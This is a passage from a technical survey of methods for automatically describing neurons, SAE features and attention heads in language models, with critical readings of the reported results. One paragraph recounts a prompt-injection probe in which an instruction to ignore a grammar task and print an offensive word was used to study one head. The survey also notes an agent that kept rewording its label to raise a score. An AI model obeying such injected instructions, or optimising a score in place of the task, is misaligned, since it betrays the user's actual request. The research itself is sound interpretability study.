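All of these labels describe the key. To describe the value, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the explainer lists of tokens linked to the neuron's output. Their first method applies vocabulary projection to the neuron's output vector and lists the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Their second method fixes the neuron's activation at a high level while the model reads 32 short random prompts, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. They also combine these lists with the usual top-activating excerpts.

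They test each label twice. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the neuron according to the label and five that should not. The label passes if the first five produce the higher average activation. For the steering test, the researchers force the neuron to a high value while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They do the same with two other randomly chosen neurons, and a judge model has to pick the set of texts that fits the label. They ran both tests on 2,560 neurons from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B:

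| Evidence behind the label | Passes input test | Passes steering test |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating excerpts | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Top-activating excerpts, best of many labels (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Tokens promoted according to the weights | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Tokens whose scores change when the neuron is forced | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three, given to one explainer | 86.2% | 41.8% |
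| All three, as separate labels joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% |
| Guessing | about 50% | 33.3% |

Labels from excerpts do very well on the input test but barely better than guessing on the steering test, so a researcher would learn very little from a Transluce label about what a neuron makes the model write. Labels from output tokens do better on the steering test but worse on the input test. The joined labels come close to the best result on both, which supports describing the key and the value separately instead of looking for one phrase that covers them.

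Even the best steering result is only 12 points above guessing. Poor labels may not be the only reason, since a single neuron changes the residual stream only a little and may be hard to steer with. For SAE features of the residual stream in the base version of the same model, the same kinds of label passed the steering test 64% to 75% of the time. Labels from vocabulary projection did worse on this test in early layers, where that method is least reliable.

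The researchers also compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 SAE features, choosing only features whose labels had both passed their tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. For the remaining 13%, the two labels had no clear connection.

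### Patterns instead of prose

Two explainers writing free text may describe the same behaviour in different words, and a phrase like "terms related to colour" may or may not include the word "colour" itself. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a small formal language modelled on the search patterns that programmers use. Its three basic elements are the *symbol*, the *lexeme* and the *field*. A symbol matches an exact string, so the symbol "color" matches only "color". A lexeme matches any form of a word, so the lexeme "color" also matches "coloring". A field matches anything in a category, so the field "color" matches "red" and "blue".

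These elements can follow one another, serve as alternatives, be optional, or apply only in a certain context. For example, a politician's surname after a title becomes `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`. A pattern for colour words that applies only in the context of politics would match "Green Party" but not "green apple".

The researchers tested the language on SAE features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, not on neurons, although the format would also work for neurons. Its labels were about as accurate as prose and had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two common prose methods. One prose label took a whole sentence to describe a feature for the sequence "54", which the language expresses as one symbol. The language therefore mainly improves precision and consistency. Its patterns also describe only the text that activates a feature, so they share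 the limitation that the steering tests exposed.

### Do agents that revise their labels do better?

A person studying a neuron tests a first label on new sentences and revises it when it fails. OpenAI's experiment with counterexamples was an early version of this process. Several newer systems do this with agents, which are language models that can run experiments and act on the results.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) have an agent repeatedly rewrite a neuron's labels, with all earlier attempts and their scores in view. On selected layers of three models, this raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 over the unrevised labels. In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, it rose from 0.46 to 0.52. There was little further gain after five rounds. Because the comparison is with unrevised labels, it does not show that revising is better than sampling several fresh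 labels and keeping the best, as Choi and colleagues did.

The same difficulty affects *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), which reports a larger experiment, mostly on SAE features. An agent tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then proposes changes. Each original label competed with up to four revised ones, so if all were equally good, a revised label would rank first up to 80% of the time. A revised label ranked first for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 64% of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini. The first two results are therefore about what chance would produce, and the third may be worse. The individual cases are more persuasive. For example, one original label referred to knowledge about technology and troubleshooting,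 and the agent found that the texts were in informal French.

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, found no average benefit from letting an agent search for examples, test hypotheses and steer the model. On 27 SAE features, the agent's labels scored 81.6%, compared with 83.8% for labels written in one attempt and only 67.6% for labels by human experts. In one case, the agent reworded a label 45 times to try to raise its score by 2%, without running another experiment. The researchers suspect that their scoring method, in which a model uses the label to predict which texts and tokens activate the feature, penalises careful labels. "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on one part of the test, while a human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. If less complete labels score higher, an agent that optimises the score will learn to write them.

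Revision is also expensive, with the agent costing between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that price, labelling every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would cost roughly $180,000 to $780,000, compared with about $21,000 for Transluce's labels. *From Input to Output* (2026) reduces the expense by letting its agent stop early. Over 250 SAE features, the agent needed 2.92 rounds on average, and only eight features reached the ten-round limit. On present evidence, agents make most sense for a small number of neurons that someone has a particular reason to study.

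### Neurons with several meanings

More effort will not help if the neuron has no single meaning. Suppose a neuron is equally active on 20 of 100 tokens, ten in legal clauses and ten in recipes, and inactive on the rest. A perfect simulator given the label "legal clauses" predicts activity on half of the active tokens and none of the inactive ones, which gives a correlation of 0.67. If the 20 tokens are divided evenly among five meanings, a perfect label for one of them scores only 0.41. A vaguer label such as "instructions" may cover more of the active tokens, but it also predicts activity on many inactive ones.

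*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) gives each neuron five labels. The method collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, instead of only the few highest. A second model converts each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. An explainer then labels each group from its 20 most activating excerpts. For one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had considered "possibly monosemantic", the labels included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

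Their main measure is the probability that a neuron is more active on a text written to fit the label than on a control text, so 0.5 means no relation. On a sample of GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, while OpenAI's single labels averaged 0.64. Much of this gap comes from picking the best of five. When the researchers gave neurons the labels of other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65. All five correct labels together also averaged 0.65, almost the same as OpenAI's. A typical PRISM label is therefore no more accurate than a typical OpenAI label, but one of the five usually fits much better than chance would explain. Another weakness is that PRISM gives five labels even to a neuron with one meaning, which the researchers address by measuring how similar the five are.

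*NeuronScope* lets the number of meanings per neuron vary. It found about five per neuron in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that it examined, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts depend on how finely the clustering divides the texts, so they are more useful for comparing neurons under one method than for determining how many meanings a neuron actually has.

Clustering can only find meanings that occur in the chosen texts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for them in the weights instead. If a weight vector represents a single concept, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix should give a few related tokens extreme scores and leave the rest near the middle. Kurtosis is a statistic that measures how far a distribution has this shape. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector w and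 searches for a nearby direction v that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The first term rewards extreme scores for a few tokens, the rest keeps v close to the original vector, and λ sets the balance between them. The method then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times per vector. This search needs no text. An explainer then labels each resulting "channel" from its top tokens and from texts that match it.

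The channels appear to separate real parts of a neuron's behaviour. Removing one from a neuron's input weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts that matched the channel and left it nearly unchanged on others. The researchers also combined the channel labels into longer descriptions of 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and had a judge model compare these with Transluce's. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, a range that labels based on the highest activations tend to miss, the judge preferred the combined descriptions in 63–69% of comparisons. However, the judge saw only texts on which the neuron was active, so it could not penalise a description for being too broad, which clearly favours descriptions assembled from dozens of channels.

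Labelling a whole MLP layer differs from labelling a single neuron because the layer's output at each token is a vector with thousands of entries, so a simulator has no single number to predict. As an intermediate step, *ADAG* (2026) labels clusters of neurons. Each cluster gets one description of the input tokens that activate it and another of the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, and a language model condenses these into a label of one to three words. To score an output description, the simulator predicts, on a scale from −10 to 10, how strongly the cluster promotes or suppresses each of several possible continuations of a prompt. This extends OpenAI's scoring method, which tests descriptions of what activates a neuron, to descriptions of effects on the output.

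## Can a head be described by watching it on text?

On a text of 64 tokens, a neuron has 64 activations, while an attention head has 2,080 attention weights, because every token has a weight for itself and for each token before it. A head's output also varies more, because a neuron can only add more or less of its one output vector, while a head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents Anthropic's tool for browsing heads, adds that a head combines two mechanisms, the QK and OV parts, and operates across the whole text.

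An explainer therefore cannot simply read a row of numbers next to a row of tokens, and few researchers have tried to label heads automatically. Only two of the 16 studies in Feldhus and Kopf's table of description methods deal with heads. Most researchers who watch heads on text simplify the problem by looking only at where a head attends or only at what it writes.

### A Python program for every head

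Hayes and colleagues chose the attention weights. They had a language model write a program for every head in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which makes 1,664 programs. For each head, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, record the head's attention weights, and keep the strongest 2.5%.
2. Put examples into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. For each sentence, the prompt lists pairs of tokens with their weights, sorted from high to low. In the published example, from the first layer of GPT-2 small, most words attend almost entirely to themselves.
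3. Ask the language model for a Python function that takes any sentence and returns the full table of attention weights. The prompt suggests looking for positional patterns (such as attending to the previous token), grammatical patterns, or a mixture. It also warns that the function will run on new sentences.
4. Run the program and find the sentences on which it does best and worst. Show the language model how the real and predicted weights differ there, and ask once for a revision. Keep whichever version fits held-out text better.

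The work cost about $150, or nine cents per head, roughly twice what Transluce paid per neuron.

The programs can be very short, like the three shown in *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li. One makes each token attend only to the next token. Another parses the sentence and links each word to its grammatical neighbours, such as a verb to its object. The third spreads a token's attention evenly over the punctuation marks that follow it. All three suit a model like BERT, which can attend to later words.

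If a head is described by a program instead of a sentence such as "attends to punctuation", anyone can run the description on new text and get the same numbers. OpenAI's method uses sentences, so it needs a simulator to turn each description into numbers, and the simulator may misapply it.

### How well do the programs fit?

Hayes and colleagues score a program by its intersection over union (IoU) with the real attention table. For each pair of tokens, they take the smaller and the larger of the real and predicted weights. The score is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones:

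IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where A is the real table and Â the predicted one. Identical tables score 1, and tables without any overlap score 0. Suppose that the third token of a text gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens so far, and that the program is "attend to the first token".

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
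| Predicted weight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Larger of the two | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The IoU is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. More generally, if a program puts a share s of the attention in the right place, it scores s/(2 − s). The same one-line program would score 0.96 on a head that puts 98% of its attention on the first token. A high average can therefore come from many attention sinks, which are easy to imitate and contribute little. In models that read from left to right, every valid program also gets the first row of the table right, because the first token can attend only to itself.

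The team reports two kinds of fit for each head, one for the program that the language model wrote for that head and one for the best program in the library, which may come from any head in the same model.

| Model | Heads | Program written for the head | Best program, appendix | Best program, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
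| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | not tested | not tested | 0.79 |

BERT had the worst fits. In every model, the best programs clearly beat random and uniform attention. For a single head, an IoU of 0.69 means that about 82% of the predicted attention is in the right place, and 0.61 means about 76%. So the main text and the appendix differ by several points on how good the best programs are. They also differ on Llama, which the main text ranks highest, while the appendix describes its fits as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's.

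Heads in the larger models were matched against a larger library of programs, which weakens the researchers' suggestion that heads become more specialised, and so easier to describe, as models grow. The best of about 700 programs will tend to fit better than the best of 144, even if the heads are no simpler.

The gap between the two kinds of fit is a more serious problem. The program written for a head was the best one for only six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704. Picking programs at random would give about one head in each model. This would be harmless if the best program were only slightly better than the head's own, but the average scores differ too much for that, especially in TinyLlama, where the average rises from 0.28 with the head's own program to 0.67 with the best one.

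The language model was mostly unable to describe the head it was given, but it produced a useful collection of programs for common patterns, from which a search could later pick a good match. In Llama, a small number of these programs recur across nearly all layers. Heads that share a program may still differ in ways the program ignores, for instance by occasionally attending to something other than the first token.

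### Putting the programs into the model

Hayes and colleagues also replace a head's attention weights with a program's output and let the rest of the model run as usual. They start with the heads that the programs fit best and work down.

The first measure of damage is perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is on real text. Replacing 25% of heads with programs raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16%. In TinyLlama, replacing just 5% of heads with a simple positional rule raised it by more than 1,000%. Programs with a higher IoU did less damage, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model.

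The researchers then used six multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning. They could replace 30–40% of heads without a significant loss of accuracy. Each test had only 200 questions, so the researchers could have missed a loss of a few points.

As a control, the researchers gave each replaced head a random program from a different category. With 25% of Llama's heads replaced this way, accuracy was close to chance, at 27.7% on HellaSwag (chance is 25%) and 48.3% on PIQA (chance is 50%). The right pattern therefore matters. This control may understate how much, because the researchers' check that the categories have distinct patterns failed, and some "wrong" programs may have been nearly right.

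However, this control is too easy to beat when the head is an attention sink. A wrong program moves the head's attention away from the sink token, and the head starts adding unwanted information to the residual stream. The model then performs worse, although it might have performed well without the head.

Comparing the programs with deleting the heads is therefore a stricter test. If the model does as well without a head as with the program, the program has captured only that the head does little. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are fairly simple, and that some models may have become more accurate at low replacement levels for reasons similar to pruning. The 30–40% figure is best read as the share of heads whose attention a simple rule can safely replace, which is a weaker claim than saying we understand what those heads contribute.

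*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) suggests another useful baseline. Its method replaces a head's attention with a fixed table of that head's average attention over many texts. A program that does no better than this table has captured the head's average behavior, but not how the head responds to particular words. Hayes and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The replacement also leaves the OV part unchanged, so even a perfect set of programs for a whole model would describe where information comes from at each step, but not what the heads do with it.

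### Why the words may not be enough

Each program takes only the text as input, whereas a head reads the residual stream, which contains information added by earlier components. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 for which this difference matters a great deal.

The head often attends between place names that do not belong together. In a set of 185 constructed sentences, each listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of cases, the country name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In ordinary text, though, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which looked senseless.

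The text was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". The later head was responding to that information. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the other 51 African countries instead, its median attention was 0.27.

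A program could reproduce this only if it recognised the charity's name and worked out where the earlier head had put the information. The researchers could trace the cause because they had a separate dictionary of features for the model's activations. They still consider their account incomplete because many of the head's other examples do not fit the pattern.

### Attention patterns as pictures

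Another way to handle a large table of weights is to treat it as an image. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision model called AP-MAE on 72 million attention patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. They hid half of each image and trained AP-MAE to fill in the missing half. They first put the weights on a logarithmic scale because the few tokens with most of the attention otherwise dominated the training.

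The trained model compresses a pattern into 512 numbers. For each head, the team collected about 110,000 patterns from Java code and random tokens and sorted them into clusters. Some clusters contained the diagonal stripes typical of induction heads, and others had vertical lines where many tokens attend to the same one. The team also found square patterns it had not seen in earlier work. These disappeared on random tokens, so they probably depend on the structure of real code.

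The clusters carry some information about the model's answers. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of code correctly, using only the cluster that each head's pattern fell into. The classifier was right 55–70% of the time, depending on the task, where guessing would give 50%.

They then set the output of the most informative heads to zero. The largest improvement was in predicting the end of a line, with a net gain of 271 correct answers out of 2,000, which the paper reports as 13.6%. The team had selected 1,000 cases that the model originally got right and 1,000 that it got wrong, so the gain could be quite different on ordinary code, which has a different mix. Removing too many heads made every answer wrong. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened after removing 100 to 400, depending on the task and on which heads the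 team chose.

AP-MAE needs no list of behaviours to look for, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has named. But someone still has to work out what the similar images in each cluster have in common and why the head produces them. Katzy and colleagues reasonably suggest using the method to choose which heads to study more closely.

### Do attention weights explain anything?

All these methods assume that it is worth knowing where a model attends. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) questioned this for an older kind of network, which reads a text word by word in both directions and then combines the results with a single attention layer. The paper argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

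Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match a standard measure of each word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the network's verdict. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between the weights and the importance measure was only 0.37. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", which looks like a good explanation of its verdict, but other weights that put the attention on "was" led to the same verdict with the same confidence.

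Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's result proves less than it seems to. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights after training, separately for each text, so no trained network had produced the alternative weights. And if several sets of weights lead to the same answer, the ones the network used can still be *an* explanation, even if they are not the only one.

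They also tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. Forcing the network to attend equally to every word barely lowered its score on sorting news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960 out of 1, so that task provides little evidence about attention either way. On diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Their most interesting test gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out important words, they should help this model too. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with the original network's weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. So the original weights contained useful information about the words. On one other task, diagnosing types of anaemia, the alternative weights worked just as well.

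Such networks mix information between words before the attention layer acts, which may explain much of the disagreement. The vector at "was" already contains information about the words around it, including "waste". Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation, since the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

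Transformers mix information from different words in every layer. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to use attention maps to study how models relate words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". They shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and found that the maps still looked linguistically meaningful. This is a good reason not to trust an attention map just because it looks plausible, although the researchers give no measurements for the result.

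They also found that by the middle layers, the vector at a token no longer closely resembled that token's original embedding. They concluded that the vector no longer stands for that word, but this doesn't follow, because the residual stream is a running sum and adding other vectors lowers the resemblance even if the information about the word is still there.

Attention weights also leave out the size of the vectors a head reads. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. By this measure, special tokens such as separators contributed little in BERT, although earlier studies had reported that BERT attends heavily to them. Conversely, *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, tokens with little attention can have much longer value vectors. A weight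 of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made every head in several models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but the predictions of GPT-2 and a small Llama model did not improve. Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention describes a model's processing without controlling it. Their evidence is limited because they confirmed the increase only for tokens five places apart, while the predictions they tested depended on tokens 40 to 90 places away.

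Changing selected heads can have a large effect on what a model does. Gandikota and Bau steered a model's descriptions by redirecting its gaze heads, and Hayes and colleagues' wrong programs reduced Llama to near guessing. Attention weights can therefore matter a great deal, but a map of one head's weights is not enough to tell whether they matter in a given case, and averaging over all heads makes this even harder to tell.

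### Watching what a head writes

Other researchers ignore the attention weights and look at the vector the head adds to the residual stream. In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) trained a separate translation from vectors to words, or lens, for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They expected these lenses to work better than the usual unembedding matrix for heads in earlier layers.

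In one example, the researchers applied the lens to head 8 in layer 9. When the prompt was a request to correct the grammar of a sentence about apples, the lens listed mostly punctuation and common words such as "and". When they added an instruction to ignore that request and print "Nazi", the list included "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich".

The result is suggestive, but the training method makes it hard to interpret. Each lens learns to predict the model's final output from one head's vector. If that vector contains information about the text's topic, the lens can learn which words usually follow, even if the head does nothing to promote them. Sakarvadia and colleagues had not yet tested whether the words a lens predicts reflect the head's causal effect. The method also takes a lot of compute. The lenses have 5.5 billion parameters in total, over 30 times as many as GPT-2 small, and took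 about 14,000 GPU hours to train.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, found a cheaper way to interpret a head's output, by looking at its effect on neurons whose function is already clear. They call these next-token neurons, because the output vector of each one closely matches the embedding of a single token. A neuron for "as", for example, makes "as" more likely as the next word. For GPT-2 Large, the method works as follows:

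1. Select the 40 neurons in each of the last five layers that match a token most closely.
2. Run 10,000 texts through the model and keep the 20 that activate each neuron most. Shorten each text from the beginning, as long as the neuron keeps at least 80% of its activation.
3. For each text, take the dot product of every head's output with the neuron's input vector. Call a head active if this value is more than two standard deviations above the average.
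4. Select heads that are active on 25–75% of the texts. Show GPT-4 the active and inactive texts, and ask it what distinguishes them.
5. Give GPT-4 only its explanation and ten new texts, and ask whether the head will be active on each.

A head's behaviour can be reduced to whether it is active on each text, which a language model can handle easily. One head that activates the "as" neuron was active on "as early as" and "as high as", but not on "such as" or "so long as". GPT-4's explanation was that the head responds to phrases about an approximate time, a range or a comparison. Two other heads activated the same neuron for "number" in different contexts, one in rankings such as "number one" and the other in phrases like "passport number".

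Many of the explanations were much less accurate. The score is the average of GPT-4's accuracy on its "active" predictions and its accuracy on its "inactive" ones. Guessing would give about 0.5, and the mean score was 0.575. Using 10 or 30 texts instead of 20 made almost no difference.

Removing a head lowered the probability of the predicted token significantly more on texts where the head was active than on other texts, so the link between head and neuron is real. But the effect was small, perhaps because other heads perform the same function or compensate for the loss.

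Each explanation also covers only what a head does for one neuron, on texts that strongly activate that neuron. It doesn't describe where the head attends, and the same head may need a different explanation for another neuron.

GPT-4 consistently failed to describe one type of head, which was active when a text was repeating an earlier phrase, as in "How many minutes are there between 4:18 PM ... How many minutes are there". This is how induction heads behave, but GPT-4 wrote that the texts had "a more complex context or multiple ideas and events". Each text repeated a different phrase, so the texts had no words or topic in common. GPT-4 was good at finding phrases and meanings shared across texts, but it missed this pattern, which consists only of a relation between two parts of the same text.

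## Can a head be described from its weights alone?

Researchers who observe a head on text can describe only what it does on that text. A head's weights are the same whatever the model reads, so they should also reveal functions that never came up in the sample. Elhelo and Geva's MAPS ("Mapping Attention head ParameterS"), one of the head-labelling methods that Feldhus and Kopf survey, relies on this.

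MAPS multiplies a head's OV matrix W by the embedding and unembedding matrices to get the table M = E·W·U. The row for "France" shows which tokens the head promotes when it attends to "France". The table has billions of entries, too many for anyone to read, so Elhelo and Geva either choose an operation and check every head for it, or choose a head and look for its strongest operations.

### Checking every head for one operation

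Elhelo and Geva define an operation by a list of token pairs, such as countries and their capitals. A head's relation score is the share of pairs for which the second token's entry is among the k highest in the first token's row. The following example uses an invented head, four countries, and k = 3.

| Country | Three highest tokens in its row | Capital included? | Language included? |
|---|---|---|---|
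| France | Paris, French, Lyon | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt | Cairo, Nile, Arabic | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Tokyo, Osaka, yen | Yes | No |
| Chile | Andes, Peru, peso | No | No |

The head scores 3/4 = 0.75 for "country to capital" and 2/4 = 0.5 for "country to language". These scores depend on k. If "Santiago" were eighth in the row for Chile, the first score would rise to 1 with k = 10. Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 for most models and relations. For Llama 3.1 they use 25, because its larger vocabulary has more variants of each word. To find heads that suppress a relation, they reverse the signs in each row and calculate the same score.

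Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models, with between 1,024 and 5,120 heads each. They count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. This threshold is low. In the Pythia models, only 32 country–capital pairs have single-token names for both the country and the capital, so a head needs just five correct pairs to pass. They therefore also scored random matrices whose entries had the same average and spread as the real weights. In five of the models, no random matrix passed. In the other model, GPT-2 XL, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

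So a head that passes has almost certainly learned something about the pairs, but the name of the relation may be too narrow to describe what it learned. The invented head passes for both capitals and languages, so "promotes words associated with a country" might describe it better than either.

### Does the score match the head's behaviour?

To test the scores against behaviour, Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England". They multiplied each head's output at the last token by the unembedding matrix and checked whether "London" was among the highest-scoring tokens. This gave each head a second relation score, based on text, which they correlated with the first across all heads. They ran the test twice, once with the head forced to attend only to "England" and once with its normal attention.

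| Relation | Llama 3.1 8B, forced | Llama 3.1 8B, normal | GPT-2 XL, forced | GPT-2 XL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying names | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

With forced attention, most correlations in Llama 3.1 8B were between 0.71 and 0.95. But this version of the test is quite easy, because a head that attends to a single token applies its OV part to that token alone, which is what M already calculates. The main difference is that the real head reads the residual stream in its own layer, while M starts from the token's embedding (in most models after one pass through the first MLP layer).

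The correlations with normal attention are more informative, and many are lower, especially in GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models. They also depend on few heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 19 of 1,024 heads score above zero for "country to capital".

The scores come from single tokens, but many names consist of several tokens. Elhelo and Geva repeated the test on such names for 11 relations in three models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was no more than 0.05 below the single-token result.

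They also removed heads to see whether the model needs them. In Pythia 12B, they set the outputs of the 75 highest-scoring "country to capital" heads to zero at the last token of prompts like "The capital of France is". Accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.00. Removing 75 random heads left it at 0.95, and removing the capital heads hardly changed accuracy on two other tasks (0.89 before, 0.90 after). The ranking of heads is therefore meaningful and quite specific to the relation. However, only 31 heads in this model pass the 15% threshold for this relation, so most of the 75 would not have received the label, and the experiment is weaker evidence for the threshold than for the ranking.

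Results for Llama 3.1 were more mixed. In the 8B model, removing the 19 heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22. But accuracy on matching nouns to pronouns stayed at 0.98 without the 35 highest-scoring heads, and accuracy on translating English words into Spanish rose from 0.94 to 0.97 without the top 54. Other components may have compensated for the missing heads, or the model may never have used those heads for these tasks, and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

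### New name-copying heads, and heads with several roles

Elhelo and Geva also looked for heads that earlier researchers had missed. In GPT-2 small, MAPS classified all three name movers from the IOI circuit as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. It found 21 other name-copying heads, six of which Wang and colleagues had already identified as backup name movers. The remaining 15 were not in the circuit.

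Head 8.11, one of the 15, is an example of a head that a study of one task could miss. Its relation score for copying names, computed from the weights, is 0.88. The text-based score is only 0.23 on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 on a prompt that gives examples of copying, such as "John->John; Donna-> Donna". The OV part can copy names on both prompts, but the head copies a name only when the QK part makes it attend to that name.

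Many heads pass for more than one relation. Elhelo and Geva sorted the relations into four categories: knowledge, language, translation, and algorithmic operations such as copying or finding a word's first letter. Of the heads that pass for at least one relation, the following shares pass in more than one category:

| Model | Heads in more than one category |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
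| Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 11% |

Larger models may have more specialised heads, but Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit a simple trend with size. Elhelo and Geva suspect this is because groups of its heads share key and value weights. Heads in the same group often implement the same relation, or one promotes what another suppresses. The percentages cover only 20 relations, so a head with one known role may have others that nobody tested.

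### Labels from GPT-4o

A list of relations cannot reveal an operation that nobody put on it. For their second approach, Elhelo and Geva let a language model look for patterns in a head's table:

1. For each token, divide the length of its embedding after multiplication by the OV matrix by its length before. If the length goes from 2 to 6, the saliency ratio is 3. Keep the 30 tokens with the highest ratios.
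2. For each of these tokens, list the five highest entries in its row of M.
3. Give the 30 lists to GPT-4o and ask for a sentence on the input tokens and another on how the head maps them to the outputs. GPT-4o can also answer "Unclear".

Listing the highest entries in the whole table instead would favor tokens with long embeddings, which tend to get high entries whatever the head does, and many of the top entries may come from a single row. In GPT-2 XL, the entries selected by the two methods hardly overlap.

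The lists can show clear patterns. Head 16.11 in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "months", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decades". Head 15.3 maps "Roosevelt" to years such as 1943 and "Confederate" to years such as 1863. Head 22.13 maps medical terms to parts of the body or branches of medicine, for example "retinal" to "eye" and "caries" to "dental".

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20–60% in the early and last layers.

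Five graduate students then checked a sample of 272 heads. For 80% of them, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed. In 87% of its errors, it described a pattern where the students saw none. If the sample is typical, GPT-4o described a nonexistent pattern for about 17% of all heads and missed a real one for about 3%, so the share of heads with a visible pattern would be slightly under half rather than 62%.

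When a pattern existed, GPT-4o usually described it well, and the students rated fewer than 2% of those descriptions as poor. But they judged only whether a description fitted the list of tokens. The prompt and ablation experiments tested only the 20 chosen relations, so they do not show that a head with one of these free-form labels performs the labelled operation on real text.

### What the token table leaves out

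MAPS can describe only operations that can be expressed as pairs of tokens, so it can't describe idioms or anything based on position. Like other vocabulary projections, it works less well in early layers. M also leaves out the bias terms, constants that some models add to a head's values and output.

The most important gap is the QK part. An induction head and a name mover can both have high entries on the diagonal of M, because both copy what they attend to. They differ in where they attend, which M does not show. Elhelo and Geva suggest adapting MAPS to the QK part, but tokens may be the wrong units there. An induction head's key depends on what an earlier head wrote at that position, so the token's own embedding would reveal little about the match.

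### Splitting a head into paired directions

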